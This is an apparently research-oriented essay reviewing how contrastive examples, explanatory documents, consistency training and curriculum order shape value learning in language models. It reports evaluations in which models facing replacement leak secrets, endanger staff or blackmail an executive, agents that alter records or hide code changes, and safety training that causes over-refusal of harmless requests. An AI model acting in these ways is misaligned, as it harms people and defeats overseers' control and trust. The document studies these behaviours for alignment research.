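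Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied the method to newer models in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user who is wrong. Consistency training raised the rate at which Gemma 3 27B avoided a user's wrong suggestion from 67.8 to 79.5 percent, without making the model less accurate on ordinary questions.

To defend against jailbreaks, they disguised harmful requests that a model refused when asked directly, and trained the model to refuse the disguised versions too. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of jailbreaks that succeeded on one test fell from 67.8 to 2.9 percent. But on a small set of harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks, the share the model answered fell from 98.1 to 73.1 percent.

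The training data may explain this loss. Every disguised request in it was harmful, so nothing in the data separated the disguise from the harm. Irpan and colleagues left out harmless disguised requests to compare the methods on their own, and they expect that adding suitable examples would reduce the unnecessary refusals. They also tried training the model's internal activity, instead of its output, to match across the direct and disguised versions of a request. This kept the share of harmless requests answered at 95.2 percent, but 52.2 percent of the jailbreaks still succeeded. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes a newer variant, in which a teacher model receives the direct request and a student model receives the disguised one.

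Consistency training can also correct a weakness of inoculation prompting, which is that repeating the training instruction can bring the unwanted behaviour back. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained inoculated models to respond with that instruction present as they would without it. The rate of misaligned answers under the instruction fell to nearly zero, and the training also helped against reworded and indirect versions of it.

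Whether the training helps with a different problem depends on what the model should do there. Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B to stay calm when a user repeatedly rejected its answers. Without this training, it produced text resembling distress. The training worked, but the share of successful jailbreaks rose from 49 to 87 percent. They suggest that the model had learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request. Training against jailbreaks more than halved sycophancy. But jailbreaks still succeeded about as often on their test (51 percent, compared with 49 percent before), so it is unclear what the model had learned.

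Both versions of a prompt can also get a bad response. Irpan and colleagues avoided this by training only on requests that the model had originally handled safely. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) taught 108 models to misbehave and then tested seven forms of consistency training on them. Most of these forms don't use pairs of prompts. The training generally reduced cheating on tasks and emergent misalignment, but it made sycophancy worse more often than better. Depending on the form, it reduced sycophancy in only 12 to 42 percent of runs.

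Some of the 108 models had learned a confounded feature. Their training data linked the word "ambiance" in restaurant reviews to particular ratings, and the test reversed that link. Consistency training made little difference to these models overall. A model can rely on an irrelevant word consistently, so training it to give consistent answers won't necessarily reduce that reliance.

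## Can explanations do the work of varied examples?

Explanations can partly replace varied examples. Documents about why a model should act in a certain way can change what it learns from ambiguous examples, even when no example separates the possible lessons. This conflicts with a strict reading of variation theory, which holds that learners must experience a difference themselves, not just be told about it. But explanations have worked best alongside examples, and *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found that 164 contrasting examples had about as much effect as tens of millions of tokens of documents.

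### The same cheeses, two values

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on chats in which the assistant stated preferences between cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. The chats fitted a general preference for affordable things and one for American things equally well. They also fitted a preference that applied only to cheese.

Before this fine-tuning, the researchers had trained two copies of a small base model, Llama 3.1-8B, on different sets of documents. Each set discussed a model spec that explained the cheese preferences, one by affordability and the other by attachment to America. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on identical chats. The first copy came to prefer cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

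The documents settled a question that the examples had left open, as a contrast between examples would. This doesn't refute variation theory's central claim. Llama's pretraining text surely included cheap and expensive things, and American and foreign ones, so it didn't need to acquire either concept. It was like the child who already notices shapes and only has to learn that "wug" means a triangle. The experiment shows that telling can be effective when the learner already has the concept, and a language model probably already has the concept of honesty.

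In the shop regression, documents could have this effect in two ways. They could give the value some weight before the first example. Or they could make the value easier to use, like an increase in its size, which would have no effect until examples gave it a weight. Li and colleagues also tested models trained on the documents and then on general chats without any cheeses. These generalized less well than models trained on both the documents and the cheese chats, which fits the second possibility somewhat better.

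### From conversations to actions

Li and colleagues then applied the method to a more serious problem, using a test in which a model works as a company's email agent and discovers that the company may replace it. The model can try to prevent this by leaking secrets or putting an employee in danger. The fine-tuning data contained only single chat exchanges, so the test differed from them in several ways at once, including the tools, the length and what the model stood to lose by behaving well.

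The spec for this experiment mostly gave reasons. It explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why an agent with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The table shows how often two models misbehaved. The baseline in the middle row used chats in which the assistant also wrote out its reasoning, a method based on what OpenAI calls deliberative alignment.

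| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor these chats | 68% | 54% |
| Chats with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then chats | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the chats alone came close to this result. The fourth prediction was that explanations and contrasts would work better together than separately. The result supports only part of that prediction, because these chats were demonstrations rather than matched contrasts.

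More example chats could partly make up for the missing documents. Li and colleagues varied the number of chats from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the documents at 41 million tokens. Without the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times as many chats to do equally well. Qwen3-32B needed about 60 times as many, or 10 times as many if the chats included written reasoning. With the largest sets of chats that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B misbehaved almost as rarely as it did with the documents, but both rates were too close to zero for the test to distinguish the two methods.

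### Rules or reasons?

AI developers differ on whether a spec should rely mainly on rules or reasons. A model that has learned the reason for a rule might work out what to do in a case the rule doesn't cover. But reasons can be vague, and a long list of specific rules covers more cases.

Li and colleagues compared three specs built on the same five rules. The first gave only the rules. The second added the reasons behind each rule. The third split each rule into many subrules until the spec was as long as the second. The amount of training was the same for all three.

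Both longer specs led to less misbehaviour than the short one. Reasons had a clearer advantage over subrules on policy misuse, the researchers' term for when a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action.

| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

This is evidence for explaining rules, but it doesn't settle whether explanations can replace varied examples. A long list of subrules also helped, and such a list is a form of variation expressed in words, since each subrule describes how a rule applies to a particular kind of case. The advantage of giving reasons may also be specific to faults like policy misuse, where the model has learned the rule but misinterprets its purpose.

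### Demonstrations that explain themselves

Explanations can also appear inside the examples. Before trying this, Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples that closely resembled their honeypot evaluations. In each one, an AI with a strong goal declined an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. Training on about 10,000 of these transcripts lowered the average rate of misbehaviour on the evaluations only from 22 to 15 percent.

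They then generated new responses with an extra instruction in the system prompt, and removed the instruction before training. The best instruction told the model to be open about its uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. The model still declined in every transcript, but reasoned more about its ethics and values. Training on these responses cut misbehaviour to about 3 percent, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens cut it to about 1 percent.

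Two of the published transcripts suggest why models learned so little from the first set. In one without the extra instruction, an AI that inspects damaged boats has the chance to sabotage a rival system. Most of its response weighs the safety of the boats against speed, and it dismisses sabotage in a sentence. A model could learn from this that sabotage is a poor way to reach the goal. In a transcript with the instruction, another AI has the chance to falsify performance data. Its response begins with its obligation not to deceive anyone and says that changing the data would be falsification. This makes it clearer which consideration decided the AI's choice.

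But the instruction also led the second AI to plan to document the problem and object through proper channels, so its response showed a better course of action as well as a better reason. The comparison shows that richer responses teach more than bare refusals, but not how much of the gain came from the reasons.

### Advice about other people's dilemmas

The most efficient training set was much less like the test. It consisted of chats in which a user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and asked Claude for advice. In one, the security architect of a power grid wants to let automated defences act on a larger share of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a number, asks what caused an earlier accident in which an automated response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests automating only the actions that are easy to reverse.

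Claude Sonnet 4 did as well on the honeypot evaluations when trained on 3 million tokens of such advice as when trained on 85 million tokens of scenarios built to resemble those evaluations. Training on the advice also led to better results on a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model learned ethical reasoning from the advice in addition to correct answers.

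A further experiment makes it unlikely that the variety of the dilemmas fully explains the result. The advice went through several drafts, and in the last step Claude compared each response with the relevant part of its constitution and rewrote the response to fit better. When the researchers skipped this step, the trained model misbehaved 19 percent of the time, not much less than the 22 percent before any of this training, even though the dilemmas were just as varied. Skipping an earlier step, in which Claude improved the wording of the users' questions, raised the rate only to 2 percent, a change within the margin of error.

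The quality of the responses therefore mattered far more than any change the researchers made to the prompts. Quality could account for effects credited to explanations as well as those credited to variety, because a rewritten response may have given wiser advice, clearer reasons or both. Researchers could separate the effect of the advice from that of the reasons by keeping each recommendation word for word and changing only the reasons for it.

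Training on explained advice may also teach a model to produce its own contrasts. In one transcript from after the training, the model learns that a company executive called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. It considers blackmailing him, telling his superiors about the affair, questioning the rushed timetable, trying to persuade people, and complying. It rejects blackmail as a betrayal of basic ethical principles and complies. The model compares different actions in the same situation, much as Patrick brought up eight meatballs in order to reject them. A single transcript can't establish that this is typical or that the training taught it, and written reasoning doesn't always reveal what determined a decision.

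Explained examples may also help in a narrower range of situations than these scores suggest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which trained on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone in that test, but it misbehaved in very different situations more often than later Claude models did. Researchers writing on Anthropic's alignment blog after the progress on blackmail describe simulated deployments in which AI agents altered records, hid a change to some code or mislabelled a transcript. In December, seven months after Kutasov and colleagues reported their results, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

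### Documents and stories without demonstrations

Training without demonstrations is a purer test of explanation. Kutasov and colleagues trained base models on documents about Claude's constitution, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, and then on a small set of general chats. Training on more than 300 million tokens of these documents, including some fiction, reduced the blackmail rate from over 60 percent to 25 percent. A version with more emphasis on stories reduced it from 65 to 19 percent. Neither the constitution nor the stories dealt with the blackmail scenario.

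This is a large effect for text with no chat-format demonstrations, and it is hard to reconcile with the prediction that explanations alone should achieve little. But models still resorted to blackmail in about a fifth of cases.

The stories complicate the result because a story is a kind of example. In an early experiment, 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that act in line with the constitution were enough to reduce misbehaviour significantly. The researchers later wrote about 12,000 stories that also narrated the character's thoughts, for instance as it set a boundary or dealt with self-criticism. Many of these stories were about ordinary difficult conversations. Adding them to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the narrated psychology was necessary, or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have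 worked as well.

The format of an explanation mattered too. Models remembered the constitution less accurately when the researchers turned the documents into chats in which a user asks about Claude's values and Claude answers. This may be because pretraining gets a model used to learning facts from documents, while chats mostly teach it how to use what it knows.

A model could also learn to recite a constitution without acting on it. It is mildly encouraging that models with better recall of the constitution also tended to blackmail less. But models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

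The effect of the documents lasted through further reinforcement learning on harmlessness. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a different result after reasoning training. Researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well in difficult situations, and another copy on the same number about AIs that choose badly. Both copies then had reasoning training in subjects such as mathematics and coding, with no safety training. The first copy still gave better answers on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents. On realistic tests as an agent, neither copy differed significantly on average from a model that had not been trained on them.

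In chat, both copies behaved at least as well as the model without the documents, and on one test the copy trained on bad behaviour did best. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may draw the model's attention to alignment, so that it later learns good behaviour more easily. In terms of the regression, the documents would increase the size of the feature without determining the sign of its weight. These documents didn't discuss a spec, and no demonstrations of good behaviour followed, so the experiment provides little evidence about the combination that worked for Li and colleagues.

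### Documents against contrasting examples

Baines and colleagues invented a world in which explanations can be compared directly with contrasts. In it, an AI dispatcher assigns trading voyages to crews of sailors. The dispatcher can choose the cheapest crew, or it can follow a charter that never mentions cost. The charter requires a crew to have enough skill, any required specialty, and fewer than three completed voyages that week. The qualifying crew with the fewest voyages that year has priority, and further rules settle ties.

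Some models first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, while control models trained on unrelated text. All of them then learned the task from 8,192 examples. In the ambiguous version, the crew selected under the charter was always also the cheapest. In another version, 2 percent of the examples (164) were contrasts, where the charter's crew was not the cheapest but was still the correct answer. The table shows how often each model followed the charter in new cases where the charter's crew was not the cheapest.

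| Model | Unrelated text, ambiguous examples | Charter documents, ambiguous examples | Unrelated text, 2% contrasts | Charter documents, 2% contrasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 22% | 65% | 65% | 88% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 75% | 85% | 91% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 37% | 90% | 77% | 92% |

The documents totaled 50 million tokens for the smallest model and 190 million for the other two. They had as much effect as 164 contrasts in one model, less in another and more in the third. Combining documents and contrasts worked best in all three models. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences may be noise. The control versions of Gemma 3 27B, which differed only in how much unrelated text they had seen, followed the charter between 26 and 43 percent of the time.

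Documents can substitute for contrasts, at least in this task, but they do so inefficiently. They may still be useful when a developer can't write the contrasts, either because she doesn't know which surface feature is confounded with the value or because the situations are too complex to demonstrate.

The documents had much less influence once any examples conflicted with them. When the 164 contrasts favoured the cheapest crew instead, the models trained on charter documents followed the charter only 9, 5 and 13 percent of the time. Even a billion tokens of documents raised the last figure only to 17 percent.

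The shop regression behaves in the same way. Suppose an explanation increases the size of honesty from 1 to 9, so that honesty contributes 0.9 of the output and tone only 0.1. Now add k formal honest requests that the assistant wrongly refuses, to a very large number of confounded examples. With the same penalty on large weights as before, the contribution of honesty becomes

0.9 / (1 + 8.1k)

A single bad example reduces it from 0.9 to about 0.1. These numbers are invented, so their resemblance to the GLM-4.5-Air results is a coincidence, but the reason for the drop is probably similar. An explanation influences what a model learns where its examples leave a question open, and even a few examples can settle that question.

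GLM-4.5-Air could still explain the charter after its behaviour had changed. It answered questions about the rules equally well whether or not its training included the 164 contrary examples, and it expressed about the same preference for following rules over making a profit. A developer who only talked to the model would not have noticed the change in behaviour. When Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning on ambiguous tasks instead of demonstrations, a version of Gemma 4 sometimes quoted phrases from the charter in its reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew. It isn't clear whether this model could no longer recall some of the rules or could recall them but didn't follow them.

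### Rules that no example demonstrates

The main hope is that explanations will cover behaviour that nobody can demonstrate. To test this, Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven rules for choosing crews out of the fine-tuning examples. All the examples now followed the charter where it conflicted with price. Models learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly even without the documents. For the two omitted rules, the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's rate of following the charter from 19 to 53 percent and Gemma 3 27B's from 26 to 37 percent. These gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents that worked through examples of the two rules with documents that only described the rules.

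Explanations worked poorly by comparison for an invented version of Python, in which every line ends with two semicolons and a statement can be true, false or "Perhaps". Models trained first on documents about all its rules and then on examples of only some of them. As fine-tuning went on, they used the remaining rules less often, possibly because they treated the examples as a complete guide to the language. This experiment is closer than the cheese experiment to the case that variation theory is about, because nothing in pretraining could have prepared the models for these particular rules.

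### Do the documents replace contrasts or contain them?

The successes could have either of two causes. A model may learn from a statement of what matters and why, in which case explanation replaces variation. Or the documents may work because they describe contrasts, so the model still encounters the differences through written descriptions.

Much of this text does contain contrasts. Claude's constitution, for example, distinguishes helping a distressed person from recommending professional help just to protect oneself, and many of the documents quote the constitution. Kutasov and colleagues told Claude not to show any real AI model misbehaving in the documents, but a document can discuss a mistake without showing Claude make it.

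The charter documents offer the best evidence so far. About half of them worked through particular cases and the rest were descriptive. When Baines and colleagues removed the worked cases but kept the total length the same, the rate at which Gemma 3 12B followed the charter fell from 65 percent to 37 percent. The control model followed it 22 percent of the time, so most of the benefit had come from the worked cases. One of these cases closely resembles what a teacher following Marton's advice might write. It compares four crews with the same number of voyages that year and the same number of days since the last one. The crews differ in how often they have deferred a voyage, which decides the matter, and in their place in a registry, which a careless clerk had used instead.

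Descriptive documents alone still raised the figure by 15 percentage points, but they also contained some contrasts. One that explains the same rule mentions two crews, Nettlewave and Pinewake, whose records differ only in that one has three deferrals and the other has one. The worked cases also resembled the task more closely, so they may have helped as practice rather than because of the differences they contained.

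A better experiment would use an invented rule and several sets of documents of equal length:

- **Explanation:** the rule and the reasons for it, with no particular cases.
- **Contrast:** pairs of cases that differ only in the aspect the rule depends on, with the outcome of each but no rule or reason.
- **Practice:** the same number of worked cases, all of which fit both the intended rule and its rival.
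- **Both:** half explanation and half contrast.
- **Control:** unrelated text.

Every model would then train on the same ambiguous examples and be tested on cases where the two rules give different answers. If explanation can replace variation, the first set should do about as well as the second. If the documents work by describing contrasts, the second set should do clearly better than the first and the third. A good result for the third would mean that resemblance to the task explains much of the worked cases' effect. Repeating the experiment with contrasting examples making up 2 percent of the fine-tuning data would show whether explanations still help when the model also trains on real contrasts.

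The first set would be difficult to write, because almost any statement of a value implies what would violate it. Even "the crew with more deferrals goes first" contrasts more with fewer, so the researchers would have to settle for documents with as little comparison as possible. The rule should also depend on a property the model can't yet recognize, unlike the charter's rules, which combine familiar ideas such as skill and waiting time. Before training, the researchers could check whether the model can sort cases by the new property and whether its internal activity distinguishes them. If a model that failed both checks could then recognize the property from a description alone, the strict reading of variation theory would be false for language models.

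## Does the order of the examples matter?

Order probably matters little for a model trained on shuffled examples. It can matter a great deal when training comes in separate stages, when the model learns from examples in its prompt, or when early training changes what the model learns from later examples. Variation theory predicts that learners do best when aspects of the examples vary one at a time and then together. Experiments with pupils gave mixed support for this prediction, and nobody seems to have tested it on a language model learning a value.

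### Stages and shuffling in the regression

Suppose the shop's developer has the original confounded examples and a set of formal honest requests. She could train the regression on both sets at once or on one after the other. The table shows the results if the constant stays at 0.

| Order of training | Contribution of value | Contribution of tone | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sets mixed | 1 | 0 | refuses to mislead |
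| Confounded examples, then formal honest | 0.1 | 0 | complies with everything |
| Formal honest, then confounded examples | 0.1 | 0.9 | refuses formal requests |

In the second row, the later stage removes the influence of tone but contains no requests to mislead, so the value never gains weight. In the third row, the formal honest requests come when the assistant already complies with everything, so it learns nothing from them.

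If training keeps alternating between the two sets, in the order of the second row, each round closes a tenth of the remaining gap. After n rounds the value contributes 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which passes 0.5 in the seventh round. Shuffling is like alternating many times in very short stages, so it leads to the mixed result whichever example comes first.

Variation theory implies that both halves of each matched pair belong in the first stage. The regression then learns the right rule immediately, and later examples that fit the rule don't change it. Starting with the generalization pattern is slightly worse. If the first stage contains only requests to mislead, in both tones, and the constant can change, the assistant partly learns to refuse everything. After a later stage of matched pairs, its output for casual honest requests is still 0.45, just below the level for refusal, compared with 0 when the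 pairs come first. Putting the pairs first therefore works better than the reverse order here, but only as well as shuffling.

### What happens in fine-tuning

In *The Free-Recipe Limit*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) imagined a student with two textbooks. The order of reading makes no difference if the student can reread until nothing changes, the books never contradict each other, and learning one thing never requires forgetting another. The researchers then did 761 fine-tuning runs, mostly on mathematics, to see what happens when these conditions fail.

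When a model learned two skills, mixing their examples led to accuracy about 2.4 percentage points higher per skill than teaching one skill after the other. About three quarters of the difference came from the skill taught first, which the model partly forgot while learning the second.

It was much less clear which skill should come first. The largest difference between two orders was 6.2 points, but two repeats of the comparison gave 1.0 point and then 1.5 points in the opposite direction. A developer who tries many orders and keeps the best may just be selecting a lucky run. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) similarly reports that changing the order of several sources of preference data altered a model about as much as retraining it did.

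Training in stages mattered far more when the data were contradictory. Chen and colleagues added 1 to the answers in half of a training set, so that the two halves followed incompatible conventions. After mixed training, 41 percent of the model's correct answers followed the altered convention. When the altered half came last in a stage of its own, 87 percent followed it. The model solved about as many problems either way. Alternating between the halves in short blocks gave nearly the same result as shuffling, even when the researchers made the blocks 27 times longer. In a similar experiment with numerals and spelled-out numbers, the effect disappeared when each question indicated which convention to use.

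A developer whose data come from two teams with different standards should therefore be careful about which team's examples come last. This risk is a reason to mix the data or label which standard each example follows. It doesn't support the recommended order, because the examples in a good contrast don't contradict each other.

Order can also strongly affect how well a network generalizes. *The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) trained a network on 0.3 percent of the possible problems in arithmetic with remainders. With a new shuffle on every pass, the network got 0.30 percent of new problems right after 5,000 passes. With two orders that stayed the same on every pass, one of them random, it reached 99.5 percent within 487 and 659 passes.

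LeDoux explains that each adjustment to a network changes what it learns from the next example. The total of these effects grows in proportion to the number of steps if they keep pointing the same way, but only with the square root if they point in random directions, so that 10,000 steps add up to 100 instead of 10,000. The result shows that a network can be far more sensitive to order than the regression is. It doesn't support grouping examples by meaning, though, because a random order worked and this task has a regular mathematical structure that honesty presumably lacks.

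### People and networks on the same tasks

In *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines* (Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues, 2018), about 200 adults learned by trial and error which trees to plant in two gardens. Success depended on how leafy a tree was in one garden and on how many branches it had in the other. Some people spent 200 trials in one garden and then 200 in the other, while others switched between gardens at random. The final test used new trees and mixed the two gardens, yet the people who had trained in one garden at a time did better.

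Networks showed the opposite pattern. They learned both rules almost perfectly from mixed practice, but after blocked practice their accuracy on the earlier garden fell to chance. Networks that had first learned to reconstruct pictures of trees forgot somewhat less. Pretraining might reduce forgetting in language models too.

This experiment doesn't test variation theory's prediction. Leafiness and branchiness both varied throughout every block, and only the rule stayed the same.

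Dekker, Otto and Summerfield (2022), in *Curriculum learning for human compositional generalization*, came much closer. People used a coloured shape to work out where to drag a pirate on a screen. In one version, the colour determined the column and the shape determined the row. People practised 9 of the 25 combinations and then had to place the pirate for the other 16 without feedback.

In the first experiment, successive practice items differed in either one feature or both. About three quarters of the people who saw one feature change at a time could place new combinations, compared with about a third of those who saw both change. Standard networks showed the opposite pattern, with 0 of 63 succeeding when one feature changed at a time and 24 of 61 when both changed. However, the two groups had practised different combinations, so the experiment did not test order alone.

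In the second experiment, everyone practised combinations from one row and one column. Some people practised in blocks, finishing the row or column before starting the other, while others saw all nine combinations shuffled. After blocked practice, 47 of 58 people generalized, compared with 36 of 60 after shuffled practice. The difference was smaller when the positions lay on rings and spokes. Standard networks did poorly under both orders, and blocked practice didn't improve their results.

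Dekker and colleagues reproduced much of the human pattern in a network by adding a mechanism that strengthens connections between inputs and outputs that change together. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* describes a related network for the garden task. Training in blocks can therefore help networks as well as people, but it helped these networks only after researchers added a mechanism that ordinary fine-tuning lacks.

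### When one aspect at a time is the wrong lesson

Separating aspects can also hurt people's learning. *Curriculum Learning in Humans and Neural Networks* (Strittmatter, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues, 2026) used a rule that depends on two features together, like x ⊕ y in the cats and dogs example. People saw moving dots and had to press one key for "yellow and up" or "blue and down", and the other key for the remaining two combinations, so knowing only the colour or only the direction didn't help.

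In one of four training sequences, one feature stayed almost constant early on. For example, the dots might be mostly yellow at first and mostly blue later. While the dots are yellow, a person can succeed by paying attention only to the direction of motion, but the same habit gives the wrong answer when they are blue. Of the 50 people trained this way, 16 percent passed the final test, compared with 40 percent of those who saw all combinations at varying levels of difficulty in random order. The pass rate was highest, at 60 percent, for the sequence that began with clear motion and gradually made it harder to see.

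Small networks also did badly after the sequence that separated the features, and they never recovered, even after very long further training on all the combinations. This training resembles the fusion stage in variation theory, so adding fusion at the end doesn't always repair a partial rule a learner has already adopted. The networks had only four hidden units, though, and a large language model would probably recover more easily.

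Values may sometimes depend on combinations of factors too. Whether an omission is dishonest can depend on both what the shop assistant leaves out and what the customer already believes. If the customer's beliefs are the same in every first-stage example, the model might learn a rule about omissions that it would have to unlearn from later examples.

### Examples in a prompt

A language model can also learn from examples in its prompt, without changing its parameters. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025) compared the two kinds of learning on a version of Dekker and colleagues' task. Networks that learned by adjusting their parameters did better with mixed examples, because blocks caused forgetting. But when Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were given nine examples in a prompt, they generalized well to new combinations and did better when the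 examples came in blocks, as people had.

Russin and colleagues suggest that these language models learned to benefit from blocks by training on ordinary text, where related things tend to appear together. Results from smaller networks trained specifically to learn from prompts supported this idea, since whether those networks benefited from blocks depended on their training data. The language models did poorly when the positions no longer followed a simple rule for each feature.

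Both language models are now old, but order still matters in newer ones. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Order Matters* that rearranging the examples in a prompt changed performance about as much as replacing them, across a range of models including GPT-5. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025), the examples showed two simple tasks and a combination of both. Accuracy varied so much with order that the researchers shuffled the examples in their main experiments. Neither result shows that the recommended order is best, but it seems more promising in prompts than in fine-tuning, because in a prompt the model can compare neighbouring examples directly.

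### Early training can have delayed effects

Developers already order the broad stages of training, for instance by putting documents about a value before demonstrations. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) shows that an effect of order can stay hidden until a later stage. The share of misaligned text rose during pretraining for some models and fell for others. At the end of pretraining, the models whose share had fallen behaved better, but fine-tuning helped them less. They ended up about as misaligned as models that had seen a high share throughout, while the models whose share had risen did as well as those that had seen only 5 percent throughout.

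A test straight after pretraining would therefore have favoured the wrong order. The recommended order could likewise have an effect that appears only after further training. Order doesn't always matter this much in pretraining, though. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), ordering text by linguistic difficulty made training more stable in small models, but the differences narrowed as models grew.

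### A curriculum for safety training

The most relevant recent study is *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026). The researchers used direct preference optimization to train three models without safety guardrails, each with 8 or 9 billion parameters, to prefer safe responses to unsafe ones. This method discourages a model from moving too far from a fixed copy of its earlier self, called the reference model.

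Their method sorts pairs of responses by difficulty. A pair is easy if the original model's answer resembles the safe response more than the unsafe one. Training has three stages, from easy to hard. Within each stage, training draws from a pool that starts with the easier pairs and grows. After each stage, the current model becomes the new reference model.

Compared with ordinary training, this reduced harmful responses on out-of-distribution tests by 13.6 percentage points and the success rate of jailbreaks by 16.5 points. The improvement was largest for kinds of harm that were rare in the training data. The table gives average rates of harmful responses for five methods, which show how much order contributed.

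| Method | Order of pairs | Growing pool | New reference models | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | random | no | no | 23.5% |
| Sequential | easy to hard | no | no | 19.3% |
| Curri-DPO | three stages, random within each | no | yes | 19.1% |
| Sqrt-Competence | easy to hard | yes | no | 13.9% |
| Full method | easy to hard in three stages | yes | yes | 9.9% |

Only the sequential method changes just the order of the pairs, and it accounts for 4.2 of the 13.6 points. A growing pool also changes how often the model sees each pair, because easy pairs are available for longer. Replacing the reference lets the model move further from where it started, which could strengthen its safety training regardless of the order. None of the five methods went from hard to easy, so it isn't certain that easy pairs need to come first.

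The study also doesn't test whether aspects should vary one at a time, since two neighbouring pairs in the difficulty ranking may differ in topic, tone and kind of harm all at once. Kumar and colleagues show that a curriculum can help with safety, but their curriculum differs from Marton's.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would resemble Dekker and colleagues' second experiment, but with a language model and a value. The shop's developer could write requests that vary in honesty, tone and topic, and train copies of one model on exactly the same set in different orders:

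- **Recommended order:** first matched pairs that differ only in honesty, then groups in which only the tone or only the topic changes, then requests in which everything varies.
- **Reverse order within the groups:** the tone and topic groups first, then the matched pairs, then the same final stage.
- **Irrelevant groups:** blocks of the same sizes, sorted by something meaningless such as the first letter of the request, then the same final stage.
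- **Shuffled:** all the requests in random order.

The first three versions need the same mixed final stage because a model may best retain what it was trained on last. The version with irrelevant groups would show whether any benefit comes from grouping by the dimension that changes or from grouping at all. Every version should use the same number of passes over the data. The developer should test each model on new combinations of tone, topic and honesty, both immediately and after some further training.

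If the recommended order clearly beat the other three, this would be good evidence for variation theory's prediction. If it beat its reverse but only tied with shuffling, the regression would be the better guide. Each version would need several runs, because single runs are unreliable. Chen and colleagues estimate that a developer who picked the best-looking comparison from single runs could trust it only if the difference were at least about 14 points, which is more than the safety curriculum's entire benefit on harmful responses.

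The same comparison would be much easier to run in a prompt. Researchers could add some separating choices to the lists in the Deep Value Benchmark and present them either grouped together or mixed in with the rest.

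## How can a trainer decide what to vary?

A trainer can find out which features influence a model by changing one feature of a test case at a time and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. Teachers do something similar to find critical aspects, the ones their pupils haven't noticed yet. The method only works for features the trainer thinks of and can change, and it doesn't show which features ought to matter.

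### How teachers find out

Teachers get their first ideas of what to vary from the subject itself, their past lessons and earlier research. They then ask their own pupils an open question and sort the answers. *Variation Theory*, a University of Hong Kong guide for teachers, describes the result as a finite set of categories, each reflecting some aspects of the topic and missing others. Suppose some pupils explain a high price by how much people want the item, and others also mention how few there are. The difference between the two answers is supply, so the first group needs a lesson in which supply varies.

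A trainer can also question a model, but observing its behaviour is safer because its answers may not match what it does. GLM-4.5-Air had stopped following its charter but could still explain it correctly.

### One change at a time

Suppose the shop's developer finds several conversations in which the assistant passed on a lie. She sorts them and sees that nearly all the requests were casual and about kettles. Either feature could be the cause, or neither. To find out, she takes a request the assistant handles correctly and writes copies that each differ from it in one respect. The table uses the regression trained on confounded examples. An output above 0.5 counts as a refusal.

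| Request | Output | Assistant's response | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal, misleading, about a toaster | 1.0 | refuses | refuse |
| The same, but casual | 0.1 | complies | refuse |
| The same, but honest | 0.9 | refuses | comply |
| The same, but about a kettle | 1.0 | refuses | refuse |

Tone has a large effect but should have none. Honesty should be the deciding factor but has almost no effect, so it is the closer counterpart to a critical aspect. The product makes no difference, so adding more requests about kettles wouldn't help. The developer should instead write casual misleading requests and formal honest ones.

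A language model needs more tests than this because its answers to the same request vary. With 100 answers to each version, a difference of up to about 14 percentage points could be chance. The developer also needs several rewordings of each request, since a casual version tends to be shorter as well as less formal. She has to repeat the test after training too, because removing one shortcut may leave the model relying on another.

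### Herd's map of the gaps

*Broadening the training set for alignment* (Herd, 2026) proposes that developers add new kinds of decisions to the training data and also vary the contexts in which the decisions occur.

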